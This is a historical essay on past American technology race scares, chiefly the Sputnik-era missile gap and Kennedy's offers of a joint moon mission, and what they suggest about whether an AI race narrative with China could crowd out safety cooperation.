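# Past technology race scares and what they teach about international cooperation on AI safety

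## What a technology race scare is and how it could displace safety cooperation

A technology race scare is a period in which officials, experts and the press in one country believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive technology, whether or not the belief is true. Americans had such a scare over Soviet missiles and spacecraft after 1957, and others in the 1980s over Japan's Fifth Generation computers and its memory chips. A similar story has since developed about artificial intelligence (AI) and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative, now well established in the United States, that the two countries are already racing to build machines far more capable than people.

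Technology race scares matter for safety because rivals who fear each other can still share a danger. Neither gains if the other launches a missile by accident or loses control of a powerful AI system. Governments can sometimes reduce such dangers together, but a common argument about AI is that talk of a race stops them. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether the older scares had that effect.

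### Terms

Safety cooperation means rivals working together to reduce accidents, misuse or loss of control. They can warn each other, share safeguards, set common standards or agree on limits. During the Cold War, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own lead in technology, so that a rival's progress counts as a loss. An American official who sees a better Japanese chip as an American defeat is thinking this way. Western analysts apply the word mainly to Japan and China, but Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, finds the same attitude among intellectuals in nearly every country during the twentieth century. Its counterpart was the habit of crediting another nation with technological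 powers that one's own lacked. In Britain that nation was first Germany, then the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Japan.

The view has a poor record as economics. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research and development, and most countries get more of their new technology from abroad than from their own inventors. Weapons are a harder case because a rival's lead in them can be a real loss. *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (Edgerton, 2007) classes techno-nationalism as an ideology, distinct from actual policies or technological realities. Even a mistaken ideology can influence governments. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on semiconductor policy, finds that studies since 2018 overwhelmingly name techno-nationalism as the main driver of national chip strategies.

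Threat inflation means describing a rival's capability or intent as greater than the available evidence supports. In 1947, the Truman administration sought public support for aid to Greece and Turkey with rhetoric that Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, admitted was sometimes "clearer than truth". Thrall and Cramer, in a volume on American foreign policy, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern than disinterested analysis would justify. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, limits the term to deliberate exaggeration, which excludes sincere alarm and honest misjudgment. The distinction is fair, but motives are hard to recover from the record, so historians can more easily start by comparing what people said with what the evidence supported at the time, and consider motive afterwards.

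A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account, gives the Royal Navy as one example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. The dilemma gets worse when leaders cannot see that others might fear them. In 1949 Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a rival's alarm is proof of its bad intentions.

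### Three claims and the evidence for each

Critics of race scares often treat three claims as one: that the race was imagined, that the response was excessive, and that the scare prevented some cooperation between the two sides. Any of these can be true without the others.

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb during the Second World War feared a German one, but the race was largely imagined. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Germany's armaments chief and its nuclear physicists thought a weapon would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project absorbed 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, but the article calls the scientists "surely right" to have pushed for it in 1942, given how little they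 knew. The scare did not displace cooperation between the two countries, because they were at war and had none.

To show that a race was imagined, one has to compare what the alarmed country believed at the time with evidence of what its rival was building, how far it had got and what its leaders intended. Dates matter because a scare can provoke a real race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold.

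Whether a response to a scare was excessive depends on what decision makers could reasonably have known, what the response cost and what it achieved. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a buildup that fits a state's security environment badly "suboptimal arming", and the Bulletin article acknowledges that a mistaken sprint need not be suboptimal. The response to a real race can also be wasteful. The cost of a scare is hard to measure because politicians use scares to pursue other aims. The Eisenhower administration used Sputnik to get a large education bill through Congress, and anyone who values the schooling would not count all of that spending as a cost of the scare.

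The claim about lost cooperation is the hardest to establish. Crowding out means that available cooperation failed because of the rivalry story and would have gone ahead without it. Showing this requires evidence of a real offer or opening from someone with the authority to deliver, and some sign that rivalry made it fail, such as minutes in which officials refuse because the rival might gain. It also requires ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as that neither side could check compliance or that a ministry wanted to protect its budget.

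Much writing on AI does not show that a race scare displaced a stronger safety agreement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race frame causes governments to delay, weaken or displace concrete limits on AI. Its examples are the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which the binding commitment was to meet again, and the voluntary risk reports of the G7's Hiroshima Process. Both are weak results reached during open rivalry, but governments often sign weak declarations on subjects where nobody is racing. To support the argument, the examples would have to include a stronger text that was within reach and that someone dropped because of rivalry with China or the United States.

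A strict test that counts refused offers will miss some lost cooperation, though, because rivalry can stop people from thinking of cooperation at all, which leaves no offer for a historian to find. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, and it recommends building, but it leaves out the possibility that neither would build.

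### A two-player example

A small model helps show how a scare could do this damage. Two governments each decide whether to cooperate on safety or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are the payoffs to the government choosing, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be this government's estimate of the chance that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating brings 4 if the rival does too and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing brings 3 if the rival cooperates and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Cooperating is the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If a scare cuts p to 0.5, the figures become 2.0 and 2.5, and the government races, even though the technology hasn't changed and the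 rival may be as willing to cooperate as before.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes of an AI race in the same order, provided that the leading countries understand the risks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people.)

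One side's fear can be enough to make both sides race. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game of this form in which each player may be a "bad type" who always chooses conflict. With the payoffs above, a government that puts the chance of a bad type higher than one in three will race whatever else it believes. A rival that knows this will race too, even if it would have preferred to cooperate. Researchers disagree about how often real conflicts arise this way. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that spirals into conflict between states that only want security should make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when the game repeats and neither side knows what the other has misread, needless conflict can remain common even if misreadings are very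 rare.

Unlike a secret intelligence estimate, public alarm in one country can also lower p in the other. Jervis points out that when a hunter voices a suspicion, the others become more likely to expect him to betray them, and so more likely to desert.

The second way a scare can displace cooperation is by raising the payoff governments expect from racing alone. Suppose that payoff rises from 3 to 5 because people have come to believe that the first to arrive wins everything. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from cooperating at every possible value of p. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance no longer helps, because even a government certain that its rival will cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by racing. A smaller increase can also matter. If the payoff to racing alone rises only to 3.6, the threshold for p rises from 0.67 to 0.83,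 so a government that had put p at 0.8 would switch from cooperating to racing.

Beliefs about how bad losing would be work the same way. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while its advocates thought catastrophe would be almost certain in that case. If the payoff for cooperating alone falls from 0 to −4, cooperating is the better choice only when p is above 0.86.

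So a scare can work through beliefs about the rival or beliefs about the prize, and the remedies differ. Inspection can raise p, as can breaking a large bargain into small steps, which lets each side check the other's conduct before risking much. These measures do little in a single round if the scare has inflated the prize, although Jervis notes that indefinite repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

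### Seven questions for the cases

Real governments rely on estimates from agencies, firms and politicians with interests of their own, so they are not single players with fixed payoffs. Given this, the model and related literature suggest seven questions to ask about each episode.

1. Can outsiders observe the rival's capability? Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions that affect cooperation. Satellites can count missile silos. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting".

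2. Who assesses that capability, and do they gain from alarm? Rosenberg observes that an agency set up to meet a threat has reason to keep the threat looking serious, and that politicians usually pay more for understating a danger than for overstating it. There are exceptions: Mitt Romney suffered in the 2012 presidential campaign for calling Russia America's greatest geopolitical foe.

3. Do the competitors think the prize goes to one winner? This is the belief that turns a 3 into a 5. Some writers expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world, while others expect countermeasures or espionage to wear the lead away.

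4. Would an accident hurt both sides? If a shared danger lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, cooperation pays once p passes one half. The danger has to be believed, however, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction.

5. Can rivals share safety knowledge without giving away capability? A lock for a warhead adds nothing to its yield. Where a safety method also makes the product stronger, sharing it looks like helping the other side to win.

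6. Do leaders have channels to the rival, and the domestic room to deal? Alarm can trap the people who raised it. In 1948 Truman approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists that he had likened to "pouring money down a rat hole", because Republicans had turned his own language about communism against him.

7. Has a frightening incident occurred? An accident or a near miss can persuade leaders that the danger is real and shared. It could equally harden them, if they blame the rival for it.

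### The choice of cases

Studying only cases in which cooperation failed would not answer these questions, because anything those cases had in common, including the scare, would look like a cause of failure. The comparison therefore includes rivals who cooperated. Washington and Moscow shared nuclear safeguards while they had missiles pointed at each other. The moon race produced offers of a joint mission, so it is a better test of whether a scare crowds out cooperation than episodes in which nobody offered to cooperate. The comparison also includes a treaty that one side broke, because governments are sometimes right to distrust their rivals.

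In the two Japanese episodes, the rival was an American ally and the contest was over industry and markets, so these cases help to separate techno-nationalism from fear of attack. They are mainly evidence about whether the race was imagined and whether the response was excessive. They are less useful for studying safety cooperation, because few people expected memory chips to cause a catastrophe that the two countries would need to prevent together.

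These cases are few and not independent. The United States is a party to all of them, and Americans who took part in the later scares remembered the earlier ones. The set also leans towards famous episodes, which are famous partly because they caused great alarm and a large response. Scares that faded without much money or policy are harder to find, and they might point to different lessons.

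## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Six weeks earlier it had tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The same type of rocket, the R-7, made both flights (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021), so the satellite was good evidence that the Soviet missile was real. A second satellite, weighing 1,120 pounds, followed on 3 November. In December the United States made its first attempt, with a satellite of about three pounds, and the rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras.

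Many Americans then concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, although two satellites could not support that conclusion. This "missile gap" was always a forecast. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, it came from comparing the number of missiles the United States then planned to have with the number analysts expected the Soviet Union to have a few years later.

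President Dwight Eisenhower had expected the satellite. His aide Andrew Goodpaster, quoted in Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, recalled that Eisenhower did not regard Sputnik itself as a threat. He was concerned with what it showed about Soviet missiles, which had worried him for three or four years. His critics saw this calm as complacency. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November 1957, and in August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy gave a speech warning of a coming missile gap, which he later made a campaign theme.

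A secret report added to the alarm. The National Security Council had ordered it in April 1957, six months before Sputnik, as a study of fallout shelters and civil defence, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. More than ninety people, led by Ford Foundation chairman H. Rowan Gaither, turned it into a review of nuclear strategy. The Security Resources Panel (1957) told Eisenhower in November that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground. It recommended putting those bombers on alert and raising the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and air defences another $25 billion, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year.

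Eisenhower's budget officials thought the government could pay for the urgent measures and still run a surplus over the five years, but that adding the shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit. Eisenhower adopted some of the military proposals and declined to build the shelters. In December the *Washington Post* reported the panel's main conclusions, but he refused to release the text, so the public saw the warnings without the reasoning or qualifications.

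The Gaither panel thought the Soviets would be more likely to agree to arms control if the United States were stronger, and that the best time to negotiate might come as soon as American bombers were on alert. William Foster, one of the panel's directors, became the first head of the US arms control agency in 1961.

### How the estimates went wrong

American intelligence agencies set out their shared view of the Soviet missile force in a series of National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record a dissent. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), written two months after Sputnik, arbitrarily defined a "substantial" missile capability as 500 ICBMs, the largest number in the series. The analysts judged that the Soviet Union could probably produce and deploy that many within two or three years of its first ten, which they expected between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

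The agencies repeated the figure in 1958, in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They warned in a footnote that they had chosen the number to measure Soviet capacity, not to predict a stockpile. That warning was easy to overlook once politicians and reporters began comparing Soviet and American totals. The analysts also had little evidence about Soviet capacity. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes arguments over how much factory floor space the Soviet Union needed to build each missile.

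By February 1960 the agencies were trying to forecast the actual Soviet programme. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* started from one possible Soviet aim, crippling the American bomber bases in mid-1961, and calculated that Moscow would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very confident of achieving it. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme this would require, so they estimated 140 to 200. Six months later they repeated the calculation and found that the result was too sensitive to small changes in the assumptions to reveal Soviet goals.

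Soviet leaders encouraged the error. In November 1959 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that a factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he didn't say how far they could fly. The Soviet Union did have many missiles that could reach Europe. In September 1961 American analysts counted 250 to 300 launchers for these medium-range missiles and concluded that Soviet claims of greatly increased striking power were based mainly on them.

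In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, completed in August 1960, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify any operational ICBM site apart from the test range. The Army's intelligence chief took this as evidence that there were few missiles and warned that ignoring it would lead to overestimation, but most of his colleagues thought it reflected how little they could see. Their caution was reasonable when so much of the Soviet Union was hidden, but it meant that failing to find sites could do little to lower the estimate.

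In a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA officer Howard Stoertz concluded that the analysts would have preferred to give no figures, but that American defence planners needed them. In a 1961 note in the same file, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and explained that the agencies gave numbers anyway because no other Soviet weapon worried them as much.

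With so little evidence, assumptions about Soviet intentions determined the estimates of Soviet missile strength. In August 1960 the Air Force expected about 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, the director of the CIA about 400, and the Army and Navy about 200, although they all had the same information. The Air Force argued that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority and would not settle for a deterrent. A high estimate also helped the Air Force compete with the Army and Navy for money, because it operated the American bombers and ICBMs. That doesn't prove anyone skewed the numbers, because an honest disagreement about Soviet aims would have produced the same pattern. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence with different assumptions, and their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. They did worse on medium-range missiles, so their method wasn't better in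 general.

All the American agencies missed how impractical the R-7 was as a weapon. Its test flights showed that it was powerful and reliable. But it needed huge, expensive launch pads, and crews took seven or eight hours to prepare it even at the best-equipped base, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile. They built four pads at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of launch facilities for R-7-based rockets in Plesetsk*, and two more at the Tyuratam test range.

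The table shows what successive estimates implied for mid-1961. The breakdown by agency comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 | What the figure measured |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Soviet capacity |
| 1958 | Between 100 and 500 | Soviet capacity |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Forecast |
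| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | Rival forecasts |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Current strength |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | Current strength |
| **R-7 pads in place, July 1961** | **4 at Plesetsk, 6 including Tyuratam** | **Later record** |

### The photographs and what Eisenhower could say

From 1956 the CIA flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union at about 60,000 feet. Each flight covered only a strip of the country, and Eisenhower allowed few of them because they violated Soviet airspace. Documents collected by the Eisenhower Foundation show that officials knew the U-2 was becoming vulnerable, because an American fighter guided by radar had completed mock attacks on one in a test. They continued the flights because they had no reliable information on where the Soviet Union was making and deploying ICBMs.

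On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers before he reached the working missile pads on his route, at Plesetsk. Two weeks later Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris. Disarmament was to have been its main subject, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident*. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles had helped to cause an incident that wrecked a negotiation. This would count as crowding out only if the leaders had been close to an agreement, and the collapse of the meeting isn't evidence that they were.

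Corona, a secret American satellite that dropped its film back to earth in a capsule, returned its first pictures in August 1960. They covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The launch sites at the test range closely resembled those in the field, so photographs of the range showed analysts what to look for. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the suspected sites were empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also reported trouble in the ICBM programme. Weapons and Warfare notes that his material had little immediate effect, because it clashed with expectations and the agencies were not yet sure he was reliable.

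The intelligence agencies soon corrected their estimate. On 6 September 1961, their views still ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. Later that month, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they settled on 10 to 25, with the Air Force dissenting. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on false arms races follows Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, in giving the official figure as exactly four, which matches the number of pads at Plesetsk but not the text of the estimate.

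Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt that there was a missile gap, since U-2 photographs had shown no deployed Soviet ICBMs, but the photographs covered too little ground to prove that none existed. As late as August 1960, his own CIA director expected about 150 Soviet missiles on launchers within a year. The estimates he received do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that he knew all along there was no gap. Weapons and Warfare, for example, says he was certain from the U-2 photographs that Khrushchev was lying.

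Eisenhower could not make a persuasive public case for his doubts about the missile gap, because publishing the U-2 photographs would have meant admitting to the flights and probably losing them. He had also seen lower estimates meet with suspicion when officials did not reveal their source. In November 1956 the CIA used U-2 photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet bomber production, and some members of Congress, who did not know about the plane, suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money. After the Soviet Union displayed the wreckage of Powers's plane, Eisenhower publicly defended the flights as a protection against another Pearl Harbor, but the photographs and the Corona satellite program stayed secret.

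When Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960, the official estimate implied that the gap was probably real. If Dulles reported it faithfully, Kennedy had reason to believe in the gap he campaigned on, though some writers infer that he knew it to be false. After taking office, he learned that the gap did not exist. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* reproduces a taped conversation in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blames the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy jokes that he helped spread it.

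### Why the build-up continued

In February 1961, McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House hurried to play down the remark. Kennedy had just won an election on the issue and could not easily announce that the gap had disappeared. In March, six months before the estimate fell, he asked Congress for more missile submarines and doubled the planned production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM.

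The September estimate also gave him reasons to go on. The analysts expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and thought Moscow could add 100 or more a year after that. They were about right this time, as a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian puts the operational force at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963. The threat was growing, but more slowly than the agencies had forecast in early 1960, when they expected 350 to 450 launchers by 1963.

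Domestic politics set the size of the American response. In *The Best and the Brightest*, the journalist David Halberstam writes that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and a member of the Gaither panel's steering committee, argued for a much smaller force. When Kennedy asked him about it, McNamara agreed that about 450 Minuteman missiles would be enough, but said that 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress. The military chiefs wanted 3,000. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) dates the thousandth Minuteman to April 1967.

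### What the money bought

The Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 with about $520 million, chiefly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from running rival space programmes. Within two years most of that work had passed to the new civilian space agency or back to the services. ARPA's other work proved more useful. It helped to pay for Corona, the spy satellite that ended the missile gap scare. From 1959 it sponsored research on detecting distant nuclear explosions, which negotiators needed for a test ban, and in the late 1960s it built the computer network from which the internet grew. The value of this work did not depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The government might have paid for some of it without Sputnik, although probably later and through agencies with less freedom.

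The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened in October 1958. It absorbed an older aircraft research body with about 8,000 staff and a budget of roughly $100 million. NASA's spending reached $401 million in the 1960 fiscal year and $744 million in 1961, before the Apollo programme to land people on the moon multiplied it. NASA launched the first successful weather satellite in April 1960. Its creation also put most American space science under a civilian agency, which could publish results and work with foreign scientists more easily than the Air Force could have.

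The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 authorised roughly $1 billion, most of it over four years. It included $295 million for student loans, 5,500 graduate fellowships, and money for science equipment and language teaching. The value of this education did not depend on whether there was a missile gap. Supporters of federal aid to schools had tried for years to pass a general bill, but disputes over racial segregation, church schools and local control had defeated them. The word "defense" helped them get past these disputes. It also brought a requirement that students who took the money swear they did not support subversive organisations, which Congress repealed in 1962.

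Together, these three programmes cost well under $2 billion in 1961, when the United States was spending more than $40 billion on defence. The missiles cost more, and much of the early spending bought weapons that were soon retired. The squadrons that Norris and Cochran list deployed a total of 183 Atlas and Titan I missiles, which used liquid fuel. The first went on alert in October 1959, and all of them were off alert by April 1965. Minuteman made some of the bases obsolete soon after crews moved in.

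Minuteman itself is easier to justify. It used solid fuel, stood ready in an underground silo and could survive many attacks that would destroy a bomber on a runway. A force that can survive a first strike gives its owner less reason to fire early and its enemy less reason to attack. The Gaither panel's proposals to disperse the bombers and improve warning were sensible for the same reason, whether the Soviets had a hundred missiles or five hundred. The Bulletin article objects that the sprint for ICBMs hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning. That is a real danger, but Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955, so the scare after Sputnik explains the pace and size of the later programme better than the decision to have one. The scare does not justify building 1,000 Minuteman missiles when the defence secretary thought 450 would do.

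### Did the build-up lead to the missiles in Cuba?

A more serious charge is that the American response pushed Khrushchev into placing nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts as false. Khrushchev had few intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but he had many shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists 156 ICBMs and more than 6,000 warheads for the United States, against 44 ICBMs and about 300 warheads for the Soviet Union, and estimates that the Cuban deployment would have doubled the Soviet missile force. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles in Cuba would have evened up the balance of power. The political scientists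 Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *We All Lost the Cold War*, treat the American build-up and Gilpatric's speech as important provocations.

Other historians give more weight to Cuba itself. The United States had sponsored an invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble*, stress Khrushchev's fear of losing his new ally. Others think he wanted leverage over West Berlin, which he had been demanding that Western troops leave. These motives are compatible, and Khrushchev gave different reasons to different people.

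The timing also weakens the charge against Minuteman in particular. Khrushchev decided on the deployment in May 1962, and the first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October, in the middle of the crisis, so he could have been reacting only to plans for the missile. The imbalance he faced came from American bombers, submarines and older missiles, and from the Soviet decision not to deploy the R-7 in large numbers. A smaller Minuteman order would have left him nearly as far behind in 1962. Gilpatric's speech, which was an attempt to correct the public record, was probably a sharper provocation than the order.

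The American build-up may have mattered more for its effect on later Soviet deployments. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that Moscow would not accept inferiority, but it saw no attempt to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Soviet planners had their own reasons for wanting a large force, including the humiliation of withdrawing from Cuba, so the American programme was not the only cause. But it gave them a force of more than 1,000 missiles to match, a number that was partly the result of American fear of a missile gap, which had been unfounded in 1960.

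## The moon race and the offers of a joint mission

The Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles in 1961, but its lead in spaceflight was real. On 12 April it sent the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Kennedy sent Khrushchev a telegram the same day, congratulating him and expressing hope that the two countries could work together in space. Eight days later he ordered a review of how the United States could get ahead. In a memorandum, *Evaluation of Space Program*, Vice President Johnson (1961) identified a moon landing as the first dramatic project in which the United States could win. In May Kennedy asked Congress to fund an Apollo landing before the end of the decade. He kept offering to make the landing a joint mission with the Soviet Union until his death.

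### The offers, 1961–1963

Kennedy raised the idea of a joint moon mission twice when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and finally that disarmament had to come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). The public did not learn of the exchange for more than two years.

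Kennedy next tried smaller projects. In a letter of 7 March 1962 he suggested a joint weather satellite system, shared tracking stations, pooled medical data and unmanned exploration of the moon. Khrushchev replied favourably within two weeks. Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, then opened talks with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Apollo Explorer's copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's official history, records that Dryden did not know whether Kennedy wanted an agreement or propaganda. A State Department official assured him that the president would go as far as the Soviets would.

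On 8 June 1962 the two men agreed on three projects. The countries would coordinate weather satellites and exchange the data, each launch a satellite to map the earth's magnetic field, and bounce radio signals off Echo II, an American balloon satellite. Each side would run its own equipment. Kennedy froze the agreement during the Cuban missile crisis, but the two governments announced it that December, and working groups settled most of the details in 1963. By January 1964 the Soviet Academy had missed most of its deadlines, although Soviet observers had tracked Echo II as promised.

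Kennedy made his most public offer at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, soon after the superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. He asked why the first flight to the moon should be a matter of national competition, and proposed a joint expedition. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* traces the wording to Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who put it into a draft without knowing whether Kennedy would accept it. Kennedy's quick approval surprised Schlesinger, who had forgotten that Kennedy had already raised the idea at Vienna.

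Kennedy's offer of a joint moon mission contained no plan, and the practical case for it was weak. Kennedy argued that separate programmes duplicated costs. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disagreed in a talk two months later. He thought that combining American and Soviet hardware would cost more in the long run and delay the landing until well into the 1970s. The Soviets could contribute useful resources, including tracking stations on their territory and experience from 380 hours of human spaceflight, compared with slightly more than 50 for the Americans. But Frye concluded that cooperation made sense only as a political bargain.

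On 12 November Kennedy ordered NASA, in National Security Action Memorandum 271, to develop proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union. He was killed ten days later, so the reply went to Lyndon Johnson at the end of January. NASA described about fifteen possible projects and preferred a gradual approach. The two sides would first meet their existing obligations, then exchange data from past flights that each could check, then outline their moon programmes, and only then look for work to share. The best prospects were unmanned flights to measure radiation and tiny meteoroids, examine the lunar surface and choose landing sites.

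One of NASA's guidelines ruled out any arrangement that would make the United States depend on Soviet performance, which left little room for a single shared landing. NASA's plan was for two national programmes that traded information, which was more realistic than the proposal in the UN speech but much less ambitious. Johnson approved the approach in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 285* (1964), and expected that by 1 May the Soviet Union would have had time to show its intentions.

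### Was Khrushchev about to accept?

In public, Soviet officials avoided a clear answer. Blagonravov had written to Dryden earlier in September 1963 that talks about a joint human landing should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the moon, which neither did until 1966. In late October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the moon. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon* reports that he wished the Americans success and said he would learn from their experience.

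The evidence that Khrushchev then changed his mind comes from his son Sergei, a former missile engineer. *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reported Sergei's claim that his father decided in early November that "maybe he should accept". Khrushchev supposedly reasoned that the Americans would find out about Soviet technology anyway, and that the Soviets might get something better in exchange.

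Sergei later gave a different reason in The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019). He said his father had refused in 1961 because joint work would show American engineers how weak the Soviet Union was, which might tempt Washington to strike first. By 1963, Sergei said, his father felt strong enough to agree. The two explanations are compatible, and the second fits the history of the missile gap, because in June 1961 Khrushchev was still bluffing about Soviet missile strength.

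Still, this account rests on Sergei's memory of private conversations, which he first reported to this news service 34 years later, and he had reason to think well of his father. The 2019 interview also places the second offer in a second Kennedy term, which never happened. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, says that most of what is known about the Soviet reaction comes from Sergei, and that partly declassified files in Moscow may hold more. The claim makes it plausible that Khrushchev was interested, but it does not show that an agreement was near, especially as the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, firmly opposed cooperation.

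### What stopped the joint landing

Military secrecy is the best-documented obstacle to a joint mission. The rocket that carried Gagarin was a version of the R-7 missile, so opening the space programme to Americans meant opening part of the missile programme too. Khrushchev told an American magazine editor in 1962 that a joint expedition was technically possible and that the military character of the rockets was the only obstacle. NASA's plan barred any exchange that touched on security unless the Soviets first supplied comparable information that Americans could verify.

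Congress was hostile to a joint mission. Kennedy had not consulted its members before the speech, and many had voted for Apollo to beat the Russians. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff that he would as soon cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas". Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. Congress then barred NASA from spending its 1964 funds on a joint human landing without congressional consent, but the ban had little effect.

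The enacted clause covered joint landings with any other country, though it is sometimes described as a ban on landings with communist countries. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, Johnson (1963) objected to the clause in principle but said it would have no practical effect, since there was no chance of a joint landing in that fiscal year. It mattered as a warning that any real agreement would have faced a fight in Congress.

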